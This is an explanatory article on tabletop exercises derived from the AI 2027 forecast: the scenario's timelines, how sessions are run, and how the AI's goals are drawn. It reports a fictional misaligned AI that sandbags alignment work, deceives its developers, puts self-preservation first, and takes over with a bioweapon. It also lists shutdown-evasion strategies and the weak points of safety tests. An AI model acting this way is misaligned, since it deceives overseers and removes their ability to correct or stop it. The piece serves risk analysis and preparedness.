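# Tabletop exercises built on published AGI scenario forecasts

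## The forecasts and the exercises that grew from them

In a tabletop exercise (TTX), people play the actors in a crisis and talk through their decisions turn by turn, guided by a facilitator. The format is well known in emergency planning. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines it as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team discuss what each of them would do, usually with a facilitator's help. The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs such exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A dozen or so people play the US government, a leading AI company, China and the AI systems themselves. They start from a dated point in *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, which the nonprofit published on 3 April 2025, and decide what happens next.

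*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of how AI might develop, backed by stated estimates. The first exercises took place before it was published, and the text draws on them.

### Starting from a forecast

An exercise can also start from a crisis that its designers invented. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one such exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's format takes ten to 16 people through two turns in two hours. In this exercise they play members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US President on national security. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the country and nobody can say who launched it. In the second, about a week later in game time, investigators have traced it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's networks. RAND wrote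 the crisis beforehand and used it in all four runs, with different people each time. It wanted to learn what information, capabilities and response plans officials would wish they had. How the agents came to exist and what AI will look like three months later matter little for that purpose.

Before the scenario came out, the AI Futures Project described its exercise as a structured way for a group to answer the question "what do we think would actually happen next". Answering that question takes a good deal of setup, which the forecast supplies: the starting state (the date, the AI capabilities and the political situation when play begins), the pace at which AI improves, and the cast.

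According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, play starts in April 2027. A US company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that does the programming work of an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. China has stolen the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can run its own version. The project starts there because it regards April 2027 as the last point in its story that comes anywhere near a robust prediction. It argues that before then, governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way, and AI companies are unlikely to have security good enough to keep China out. After that point, governments start to consider extreme moves, and any single storyline is much less useful.

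So the exercise begins at about the point where the authors are no longer confident in their own scenario, which seems a sensible place to let other people decide what happens next. The players also inherit any errors in the forecast up to that point. A group that starts with a superhuman coder in April 2027 can explore what a president might do about it, but it can't learn whether such a coder will exist by then, or whether China will have a copy.

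### The story in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, a stand-in for whichever American firm is ahead. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. The authors track the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods as opposed to more computing power. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company gets as much of this research done in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, and by January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has tripled the pace. In February China steals Agent-2's weights and hands them to its own leading company, DeepCent. March brings Agent-3, the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders sped up 30 times, yet overall algorithmic progress is only four times faster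 than it would be without AI, since coding is just one of the things that research needs. (The theft in the story is of Agent-2, one generation behind. If the About page means what it seems to mean, the exercise deals the Chinese player a stronger hand, a copy of the superhuman coder itself.)

By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest, except in a narrow area where they could be checked. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4. The first sign of trouble is that copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when noise is added to them, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do those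 tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also keep picking up thoughts of deception and takeover, though none of this is proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

At this point the AI Futures Project's scenario splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 gains power mostly by giving Washington better advice than it has ever had. According to the project's *Summary*, once the AI has enough robots to manage without people, it releases a bioweapon that kills everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a less capable model,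 outside researchers join the alignment work, and the company adopts a design whose reasoning humans can monitor. This leads to a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. It is aligned to a small committee of executives and officials who, luckily, use it in a way that is largely good for the world. The AI Futures Project, which recommends neither ending, wrote the race ending first, as the continuation it found most plausible, and then looked for the likeliest route from the same branching point to a world where humans stay in control.

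### What the authors believed about 2027, and what they expect now

The title misled a fair number of readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. If the probability peaks in 2027 and then declines over decades, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will more likely than not arrive after it. Co-author Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's timeline had been close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they finished, it was a little fast for them.

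Since then the estimates have moved later, then earlier. An update in July 2025 moved the forecast's median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures of AI progress had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later revised, on preliminary analysis, to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their timelines slightly again.

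The biggest jump in the forecasts came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows progress much. They define it as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. They changed their minds because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

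This depends heavily on one estimate. METR itself would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, so outsiders can't check it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites contrary evidence, arguing from usage figures inside OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research work than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap is widening. The update says it was posted quickly and may contain modelling errors, though probably none that would overturn the conclusion. Given how far the forecasters' dates have moved in eighteen months, it seems wise to treat any exercise's start date as provisional.

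### From a role-playing game to a standing offer

Kokotajlo, who worked on scenario planning at OpenAI before he left to forecast independently, had earlier sketched a more playful exercise, a role-playing game in the style of *Dungeons & Dragons*. The players are the AI, which is secretly misaligned and trying to take over the world, while the game master runs the company, its scientists and the politicians in Washington. Two rules were meant to represent the AI's superior intelligence. Players could stop the clock and confer for as long as they liked, which stood for faster thinking, and could use tokens to undo a bad move, which stood for better judgement. Human oversight was represented by a list of forbidden words that would raise the alarm if anyone spoke them. Kokotajlo hoped the game would dispel the idea that people can always just switch an AI off. He also hoped to learn from watching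 machine-learning researchers and policy people play, because their moves might hint at how their real counterparts would behave.

The second hope carried over into the exercises that the AI Futures Project went on to run, in which most of the roles are human and one is the AI. The group was already describing these sessions publicly while *AI 2027* was still in draft. At that stage, the game started in early 2027 with a slightly different opening milestone, a "weak autonomous remote worker", and the group reported more than 100 players and an average rating above 8 out of 10. People who volunteer for a four-hour game about AGI are probably easy to please, so the rating is little evidence of whether the sessions taught them anything true.

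The number of exercises is hard to establish because the group's own figures differ. Its introduction to the scenario cites about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Secondhand accounts can easily mistake the second figure for the number of players. The credits on the About page mention "more than a dozen" exercises with hundreds of different people, but further down the same page the group reports over 30 iterations. SHRM, the human-resources association, lists the exercise as having been facilitated for more than 200 people. These figures are compatible if they date from different times. At the group's recommended size of eight to 14 players, 25 sessions would fill between 200 and 350 seats. "Over 30" seems to be the highest total the group has published, and it is probably old, since the same page still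 introduces the AI Futures Project as a new nonprofit.

The sessions have certainly continued. The About page invites anyone who wants to run the exercise, or to have the group run it for them, to fill in a form. In 2025 the group also advertised for a developer to build an online version, with language models playing the other characters and an eventual audience in the millions. The AI Futures Project now lists tabletop exercises among its managing director's duties, next to media relations and hiring. (Its main publication of 2026 was a proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July.)

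Local groups have also run the exercise. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, held by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance at a community space in 2026, begins in January 2028, nine months later than the original. In its premise, a frontier American company already has an AI that can do a remote worker's job and program as well as the firm's top engineers. The organisers give no reason for the later start, but it fits the longer timelines that the forecasters held for most of the intervening period. The new starting state also shows how quickly such premises can become outdated, since under the November forecast AI will probably have overtaken human AI researchers before January 2028.

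### Who has played

The AI Futures Project lists researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among past participants, along with congressional staffers and journalists. Its older description mentions "D.C. policymakers", which could mean almost anyone with a policy job in Washington. These statements come from the organisers and don't give participants' names, numbers or seniority. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since Kokotajlo came from OpenAI and the acknowledgements for *AI 2027* include many people from the AI companies and Washington policy circles, though reviewing a draft doesn't mean someone played. But the statements don't show that people who would hold real authority in such a crisis have rehearsed it.

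Confidentiality can make this worse. Many policy meetings run under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, the speaker's affiliation, or who else attended. The AI Futures Project's public descriptions of the exercise don't mention the rule, so only participants can say whether it covered a particular session. The rule encourages candour from people who worry about their employers' reactions, but it leaves outsiders without much of the information they need to interpret the result. Suppose a write-up reports that the player acting as President refused to shut down a suspect AI. If the player was a former White House official, the choice is weak evidence about how a White House might act, but if the player was a graduate student in machine learning, it mostly shows how machine-learning students imagine a president would act.

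## How a session is set up and run

The AI Futures Project describes its exercise in a few short paragraphs, with almost nothing about the rules. Local hosts have posted fuller announcements and some players have written about their sessions, so it is fairly clear how a session generally runs, though details vary by facilitator.

### Two starting states

The 2025 version opens in April 2027, the last point that the organisers consider close to a robust prediction, when the US and China both have a superhuman coder. The organisers chose this starting point partly because the race to AGI already appears to be tightening. AI is speeding up research on both sides when play begins, and the players can try to win the race, slow it or call it off.

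In the January 2028 version that the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance used, the AI works like a remote employee. It is weaker than the superhuman coder at coding, where it only equals the company's best engineers, but broader, matching human experts across a growing range of other tasks. These abilities put it close to the "weak autonomous remote worker" that the game opened with before the scenario came out. The announcement doesn't mention stolen weights. If that omission isn't just for brevity, China's position changes a good deal, because a Chinese player without a copy of the model has to steal it, build their own or bargain.

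The game may start later because the AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened, though no source confirms this and the dates don't match closely. The project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) reported that improvements to the model since April had pushed back its median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, but the start of the game moved by only nine months. January 2028 is much closer to Kokotajlo's mid-2028 median from early 2026, and someone may have picked a date near the shorter forecasts.

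The later date also changes the politics. The next US presidential election is ten months away in January 2028, compared with nineteen in April 2027, so whoever plays the President has different concerns.

Members of Sentinel, an emergency-response group, reported in *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* that the rules, printouts and other materials for one AGI wargame took about a month of person-hours. The people running the game found it laborious to vary the opening situation or the speed of AI progress. This may be one reason groups tend to reuse an existing premise.

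### Reading and casting

Players don't have to prepare much. The Montréal organisers recommend reading the scenario beforehand. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival asked people attending a Munich session to spend at least ten minutes on the scenario's website, and planned a recap before play. Ten minutes is enough to read the summary and perhaps the first few months of the story, so some players may well know the forecast closely while others have only skimmed it.

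Each player then needs a role. In Munich the players chose their own. In the session Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the organisers chose the roles, and Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was assigned the role of the AI. Casting by expertise had an advantage there, since players were supposed to draw on their experience in fields such as AI and national security.

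The Montréal announcement names the roles without listing their powers. In a free-form game a player can attempt whatever the real actor could, which comes to something like this:

- The US government can regulate AI companies or take them over, restrict chip exports, order cyberattacks or military action, and negotiate with China. It doesn't build the AI itself, so it depends heavily on what the company tells it.
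- The leading company's management decides what to train next, how many copies to run, how much computing power goes to safety work, and when to inform Washington.
- The company's safety team can test the AI and warn people about it, through the proper channels or through a leak. It has more information than authority.
- China can put more of its chips and researchers into catching up, or it can spy, sabotage, threaten Taiwan or offer a deal.
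- The press and public can investigate, publish and protest, and so make some choices expensive for everyone else.
- The AIs do much of the research and give advice, and their player decides how honestly. A roll of the dice at the start settles what they want.

The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", plays the rest of the world.

This cast varies between sessions. At Adler's table, people played a President and a Chief of Staff, and one man played the entire AI safety community. Parzival offered roles as named people and organisations, including Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, the *New York Times* and SSI (Safe Superintelligence, an American AI company), as well as a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem".

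The choice of roles is partly a forecast. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that the future would more likely contain many AI systems of different sizes, with different goals, all competing for computing power. Kokotajlo replied that the group's wargames usually model just a leading company and a handful of close followers because returns to scale in AI are strong and winner-take-all dynamics will intensify. He may be right, but a session with those roles can't test his claim, because no one plays the small competitors that might have proved him wrong, and they act only if the facilitator thinks of them.

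The same goes for countries. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a game designer describes playing D. Scott Phoenix's *The Endgame*, a similar game for about 40 people. An earlier version included the European Union, but its players apparently found little to do. The designer still worries that including only the US and China may presuppose a conflict between them. But with eight to 14 seats, an organiser has to leave most of the world to the facilitator, and adding a country doesn't help much if its player will be bored for four hours.

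### Acting the part

The Montréal organisers ask each player to do what the actor "realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives". They say the group should aim to build the most plausible branch of the future it can. This is an old idea in military gaming. The US Army War College (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* correspondent who watched one of its wargames in 1914 and insisted that the officers were playing "to get results and experience" rather than to see who would win.

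Characters still have goals, and Adler describes players making choices to achieve them. A Chinese leader who wants to overtake the United States should try to. The instruction is meant to stop players from treating the goal as a score or replacing it with their own. Suppose someone who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everybody plays the company's chief executive. She could shut down the project in the first turn and consider that a win. But if a real chief executive under pressure from investors and rivals wouldn't do that, the group has learned nothing about what would actually happen. By contrast, a game by Contrary Research that borrows its setting from *AI 2027* gives each team a win condition and a score, according to its website. This probably makes bargaining livelier, but it also rewards moves that no government would risk.

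Players find the words "given its knowledge" harder to obey. The organisers want people to have read the scenario, and anyone who has read it knows that Agent-4 is deceiving its makers, which the characters can only suspect. A player who, as President, halts everything at the first odd test result may be showing good judgement or acting on what they remember from the scenario. Drawing the AI's goals at random and keeping the draw secret helps, because even a careful reader then can't be sure that this AI is misaligned.

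Players also have to know how the real actor thinks. Sentient Futures, which adapted the exercise for animal advocates, admits in *AGI Animals Wargame* that its game was only as good as the participants' ability to model their characters' perspectives. The Chinese government is probably the role that players understand least. Sentinel's members report that the AGI wargame they describe had no experts to play that role, and occasionally none for the US government or the technical roles. The AI Futures Project's list of past participants doesn't suggest that China specialists are easy to find either. When the Chinese player refuses a deal or launches an attack, the other players may mostly be learning what Americans expect China to do.

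### The turn and the clock

Each turn begins with discussion, and players need to be able to talk in private as well as across the table. The chief executive may want to tell the President about a safety problem before the press hears of it, for example, and the Chinese player may want to sound out Washington. Contrary Research allows two minutes for open discussion and two for private conversations in the corners of the room before the teams submit their secret orders. The AI Futures Project doesn't include such a timetable in its public description, so whoever runs the session decides how to arrange the discussions.

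The players then describe their actions in ordinary words. Many actions need no ruling. For example, if the company's management decides to move a tenth of its computing power to safety research, the move happens because management has the authority and the chips. When another actor would resist an action, the facilitator decides the result. In Montréal's version, the facilitator rolls dice only if the outcome is uncertain.

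Finally the clock moves forward and the AI improves. In Adler's session, its abilities, including its ability to train more powerful AIs, grew at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast. In the game that Sentinel's members describe, the people running it drew a graph of the best AI inside each company or national project, plus any rogue AIs. For simplicity, they left out other things they would have liked to track, such as each project's computing power. If the players agree to slow down, or one of them wrecks a data centre, the published pace no longer applies and the facilitator has to estimate a new one.

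In the Montréal version, a turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, and the whole session takes three to four hours. Each of Adler's rounds also lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. The AI Futures Project says the exercise takes four hours, though a commenter on the game designer's post who had played one of its wargames remembered it taking more than six.

A four-hour session has time for at most eight turns of this length, and fewer once the introduction and closing discussion are included. Each minute of play represents one to three days, so a President who takes ten minutes to decide uses up ten days to a month. This imitates a crisis fairly well in some ways, but nobody has time to commission a report or consult an ally properly.

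A turn of a given length covers more progress as the AI improves. In the scenario for September 2027, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a one-month turn contains about four years of progress and a three-month turn contains thirteen. A facilitator who wants the humans to have much say at that stage presumably has to use the shorter turns.

### An invented turn

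An invented example shows how a ruling works and how much depends on it. A group began from the 2025 starting state and has reached June 2027 in the exercise. The chief executive has told the President privately that China is getting more out of its stolen AI coder than anyone expected. The President publicly offers Beijing talks on limiting AI and secretly orders a cyberattack on the data centre where the stolen copy runs. The Chinese player declares that he is moving his chips to a single guarded site. The safety team asks for a month to test the next model, and the chief executive refuses.

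The refusal takes effect without a roll. The cyberattack is contested, so the facilitator sets odds. She reasons that American intelligence agencies are good at cyberattacks and now have a superhuman coder to help them. She rules that the attack succeeds on a total of 6 or more with two dice, which happens in 26 of 36 equally likely rolls, or 72% of the time. She rolls a 3 and a 4, so the attack works, and she announces that the Chinese project has lost two weeks.

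A different facilitator might think that a guarded site with no internet connection is very hard to reach, and ask for 9 or more, which has a 10 in 36 (28%) chance. The same roll of 7 would then make the attack fail. Both facilitators could defend their number, but they would reach opposite results on any roll of 6, 7 or 8, which happens in 16 cases out of 36 (44%).

The dice also make the process look more objective than it is, because the first facilitator chose the two-week delay without rolling. Suppose the second facilitator, who doubts that the attack will work, also believes that a successful one would set China back three months. Her ruling delays China by an average of 28% of thirteen weeks, or about 3.6 weeks. The first facilitator's ruling delays it by an average of 72% of two weeks, or about 1.4 weeks, so the more sceptical facilitator gives the attack more than twice the effect.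 The difference could easily decide the game. In the scenario, China is two months behind when the Oversight Committee has to choose whether to keep using Agent-4. A three-month delay would extend that lead to five months, and the committee would find it much easier to stop.

Such differences compound when a plan has several steps. A plan that needs three successes in a row works 38% of the time if each step has a 72% chance, but about 2% of the time if each has a 28% chance. Negotiating a treaty, seizing a company and taking over the world all take many steps, so moderate differences in how optimistic facilitators are about each step can determine whether an entire strategy looks promising or hopeless.

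The choice of facilitator therefore matters. The facilitator in Adler's session was a member of the *AI 2027* team, which made sense because few people have thought as hard about what a superhuman coder could do in a given month. But the authors' views then influence every contested ruling as well as the starting state and the pace of AI progress, so a session that unfolds much like the scenario is rather weak confirmation of it. Outcomes that surprise the facilitator are more informative, though even these must fit the facilitator's own sense of what is possible.

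### Free judgement or fixed rules

Fixed rules would remove some of this discretion. Many wargames give players a menu of moves and use tables to determine the consequences. Others, including the AI Futures exercise, let players describe whatever they want to do, and a person decides the outcome.

The main argument for free judgement is that nobody knows enough to write the tables. A rule for cyberattacks by a superhuman coder would depend on how effective such attacks are, and no one has ever seen one. The designer would have to guess, just as the facilitator does, but months earlier and without hearing the player's plan. A menu also limits players to what the designer thought of, which is a serious drawback in an exercise meant to find out what people would do in a situation none of them has been in.

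Free judgement also has a respectable history. In the nineteenth century, Prussian officers tired of elaborate rulebooks turned to "free Kriegsspiel", in which an experienced umpire decided the outcome of each move. The US Army War College has drawn on this tradition for a wargame in which large language models write the scenarios. But a facilitator ruling on superintelligence has to extrapolate, without the long experience of real armies that a Prussian umpire could draw on.

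The game designer's complaints about *The Endgame*, which also relied on the game master's discretion, are more practical. OpenAI's players could just declare that they were releasing a new model, and China's that they were launching cyberattacks. Nothing limited how much a team could do in a turn, and players couldn't tell in advance what the game master would allow. The designer would limit the companies' actions with five resources: fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. The commenter who had played both *The Endgame* and an AI Futures wargame had a similar frustration with both. This player wanted accurate responses to creative strategies, and felt that the game master's need to make quick, ad hoc calls got in the way.

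A team of researchers from Cambridge and other universities has tried both free-form play and fixed rules. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge describes the history of its AI strategy game. Four to 12 people play governments and technology companies in turns of two years. From 2018 the game was a free-form role play, and an expert facilitator narrated the result of every action, public or secret. The designers later wrote rules for the actors' powers and resources, the research they could do, and how actions and random events played out. According to the centre, this made sessions more consistent, let a wider range of people take part fully, and required less expertise from the facilitator.

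These are real gains, and the last would matter to the AI Futures Project if it wants strangers to run its exercise. But CSER has kept the older approach too. Its five versions include a free-form one for large groups and another for training AI researchers and high-level decision-makers, much the same people the AI Futures Project tries to attract. Free judgement seems better for players who know the field, because they can propose moves that a designer would never have listed and can argue with a bad ruling.

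Sessions are hard to compare. When two groups start from the same state and one loses control of its AI, the cause may be a decision by the President, the goals the AI player drew, or a facilitator who asked for a 9 where another would have asked for a 6.

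## How a misaligned AI enters the game

*AI 2027* specifies that its AI is misaligned and what its goals are, whereas the exercise leaves both to dice. Before the first turn, the AI player (the participant who plays one or more AI systems) makes a goal draw, a random roll that gives the AI aligned, misaligned or mixed goals. The AI Futures Project confirms that in its sessions the AGI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't.

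### Goals that players have drawn

Adler rolled an AI that wasn't evil but had to put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity whenever the two conflicted. An AI like this could give honest advice and do excellent research for months. The conflict arises when someone wants to shut it down or replace it, which AI companies routinely do to their models.

The AI in another session badly wanted power but accepted some ethical limits on how to get it. It also partly wanted to follow its spec, the document that sets out how a company wants its model to behave. The players used OpenAI's published spec as a reference. To the extent that the AI cared about the spec, it put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to the model, second. Whoever wrote the prompt therefore had considerable influence over the AI, which mattered when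 people inside an American company fought over control of it.

A third group started with an AI that followed its spec but was prone to short-sighted reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task well. One participant called this mix optimistic and didn't think the session was realistic.

All three AIs had mixed goals, and none was much like a film villain. Fully aligned AIs come up too, and in at least one session the other players didn't know the AI was aligned. People probably write about strange draws more often than dull ones, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often each kind of AI comes up. The AI Futures Project's public descriptions don't list the possible goals or their probabilities. The closest substitute is the forecast of AI goals published with the scenario.

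### The forecast behind the scenario

Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers what Agent-3, the scenario's superhuman coder, would want. The 2025 version of the exercise opens with an AI at that level, so the forecast and the draw deal with nearly the same question. The forecast has six categories:

- The AI follows its written specification, even where the developers meant something else.
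- It does what the developers intended, even where that contradicts the specification.
- It ends up with an unintended version of either. For example, training may instil helpfulness more easily than honesty.
- It wants reinforcement, meaning the high scores that it got in training.
- It wants proxies, things that happened to go along with high scores in training. These include knowledge, resources and power, which help with almost any goal.
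- It wants something else, such as a goal absorbed from science fiction or reached through moral philosophy.

The forecast illustrates proxies with an experiment in which researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese always lay towards the top right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network went past the cheese and headed for the top-right corner. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner had earned equally good scores in training, so the scores couldn't show which goal the network had learned.

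The scenario's three full-time authors each estimated how likely each category was to feature prominently in Agent-3's goals. They also gave probabilities for two kinds of mixture.

| Goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified goals | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended goals | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Unintended version of these | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reinforcement | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including power and resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
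| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else mixture | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted mixture | 40% | 90% | 80% |

The first six rows add up to more than 100% (260% for Kokotajlo and 250% for the other two) because several kinds of goal can be prominent in the same AI. Each author therefore expects an AI to have about two and a half of the six on average. The draws that players have described look consistent with that.

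An AI with a weighted mixture of goals balances them all the time, like someone who gives a tenth of their income to charity and spends the rest on themselves. An AI with an if-else mixture pursues one goal under some condition and another otherwise. Adler's AI seems closer to the second kind, since it could care about humanity until its own survival was at stake. An AI that weighs power against helpfulness may take a little power at every opportunity, and the other players might notice the pattern, whereas an if-else AI may give no sign of its other goal until its condition is met.

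A facilitator couldn't use these figures directly as odds for the draw. Kokotajlo gives specified goals 25% and proxies 50%, but the two could appear together a quarter of the time or never. An AI that follows its spec and also has power as a goal is quite different to play against from one that only follows its spec, so the facilitator would need a probability for each combination. The odds would also depend on whose estimates the facilitator used. Larsen gives reinforcement a 5% chance of featuring prominently, while Kokotajlo gives it 50%.

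Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote the list of hypotheses because they didn't know what the AI would want. The scenario needed a specific answer, so they chose an AI that comes to value things like power for their own sake, an outcome he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. They also didn't fully agree on what an aligned AI would do. Kokotajlo thought it would follow the spec, while Lifland leaned towards it following the developers' intentions. Lifland said the AI in the story is misaligned probably just because that was the team's median view when they started.

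Drawing the AI's goals at random seems like a good response to this much uncertainty about them. A written scenario has to commit to one guess, which is unlikely to be right, whereas thirty sessions can try many. Someone still has to guess the odds, though, and a table of odds weighted towards misalignment would make the game harder for the humans however well they played.

### What only the AI player knows

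The AI player knows what the AI wants and whether it's telling the truth. Everyone else has to work this out from its behaviour. Meanwhile the AI gets more capable with each turn and may start to build its own successor. An AI player who does so has an alignment problem too, because the successor might not share the AI's goals. (In one session, several misaligned AIs basically refused to build superintelligences that they didn't expect to be able to control.)

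Adler says his roll set the values his AI would start with. In the scenario, further training changes an AI's values. Agent-3 has a heavily distorted version of its spec, and more distortion leaves Agent-4 with proxies. A session that keeps the same values throughout leaves out this drift, so it may miss the possibility that a company starts with a fairly trustworthy AI and makes it untrustworthy through further training.

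Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would usually do better to stay inside its company than to escape as soon as possible. The leading companies own most of the computing power, so an escaped AI would have trouble keeping up with the AIs still inside, and people who noticed the escape would unite against it. An AI that stays can shape its successor and become a trusted adviser, as in the race ending. An AI player who accepts this reasoning will spend much of the game being useful. An aligned AI would do the same, so players in human roles don't learn much from good behaviour.

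The company's safety team has the best chance of discovering the AI's goals. Some tables also have a player for the wider safety community, who could act as an outside evaluator if the company grants access. According to the Kokotajlo forecast, a competent team should be able to catch an AI that cares only about reinforcement. The team could build a honeypot, a staged situation in which the AI earns a high score for plainly violating its spec.

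The AI that sought power within ethical limits was harder to catch. The American companies' safety tests missed it because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of draws are aligned, a third are mixtures like this one and a third are flagrantly misaligned. The safety team has a test that catches three quarters of the flagrant cases and nothing else. If the AI passes, the chance that it's flagrantly misaligned falls from 33% to 11%, but the chance that it's a mixture rises from 33% to 44%. The company would probably feel reassured, even though the AI would still be more likely than not to have goals its developers didn't intend.

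Players can also mistake an aligned AI for a misaligned one. In the session where the American AI was aligned, it openly held back some of its abilities, and the American side took this as a sign of misalignment.

The exercise doesn't model testing very well. Real evaluators can run a model in thousands of situations and examine its internal activity, while the safety team in a session might get a few questions and a ruling from the facilitator. But the team can also watch the AI player's face, and some players are bad at hiding a lie.

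### One AI or many

The 2025 version has at least two AIs from the start, because China is running a stolen copy. Copies with identical weights should start with much the same goals, but each side can then train its own further. In some sessions, different players apparently control the AIs, since one account mentions a "western AGI player".

The odds depend heavily on the number of separate draws. Suppose each AI has a one in three chance of being aligned. If three leading AIs share a single draw, there's a 33% chance that all are aligned and a 67% chance that none is. If each has its own draw, the chance that all three are aligned drops to about 4%, but the chance that at least one is aligned rises to 70%. The humans would then often have an honest AI to warn them about the others, if they could tell which one it was. Lifland told AXRP that he's pretty uncertain how closely alignment would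 be correlated across AIs. He also thinks misaligned AIs could probably cooperate, depending on how similar their goals were.

Copies of the same model can also have different goals if their operators give them different instructions. In the session with the power-seeking AI, copies under different system prompts often came into conflict. For part of that game, the best model was available only inside the company that built it, and one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the others. In another phase, the public had frontier models too. These had little effect on the outcome, though one participant thought they could have changed it if there had been a pause.

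A commenter on that session thought it still had far too few AIs. The commenter expects many of an AI's goals to come from its system prompt and surrounding software, with the spec mostly setting limits. On this view, one set of weights run with a thousand different prompts amounts to a thousand equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, and the real world would have thousands or millions of them.

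Kokotajlo replied that the game did contain thousands or millions of small factions, but that computing power was very unevenly distributed among them. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt, perhaps with a few variants that worked well together. They made up 20% of all AIs at first and a bit more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. He therefore thinks it's reasonable to model the world as one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble and raise warnings but have little power.

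This is a good answer to the worry about numbers, because a million AIs on a tenth of the world's chips can't do what one faction with half the chips can. But people at the table decided how the game's world worked, so the 90% figure isn't evidence about how concentrated computing power will be in the real world. Lifland now thinks a close race between companies is more likely than the scenario assumed, partly because computing power hasn't become very concentrated. That would still leave a handful of large factions, so Kokotajlo's approximation may still hold, but those factions could have a wider variety of goals.

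The minor AIs may also deserve more attention than their share of the chips suggests. If the humans' main problem is that they don't know the leading AI's goals, a warning from a weaker AI could be very useful. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander argues that freely available models would be too weak to act as an effective check, because they lag the leaders by a year or two and the whole intelligence explosion takes about that long. This doesn't really answer the commenter, who was thinking of copies of the best model, but it does apply when the leading company keeps that model to itself.

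### Playing something smarter than oneself

The main objection is that no human can play a superintelligence. Adler concedes that a real one could probably have improved on every plan he made. The gap is large even at the start. Agent-3's workforce, at the size and speed given in the scenario, does about 125,000 years of a top coder's work in a one-month turn, which the AI player has about half an hour to play.

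There is some evidence that AI players miss plausible moves. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why Agent-4 had not prepared for a possible shutdown, for example by arranging a way back into the company's systems, letting a competitor steal it, or influencing the people who would decide its fate. One of the authors called this the best objection they had received so far. The author was not sure that these strategies were low-risk, but admitted that none of them had come up in the group's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The group had run about 25 sessions by then.

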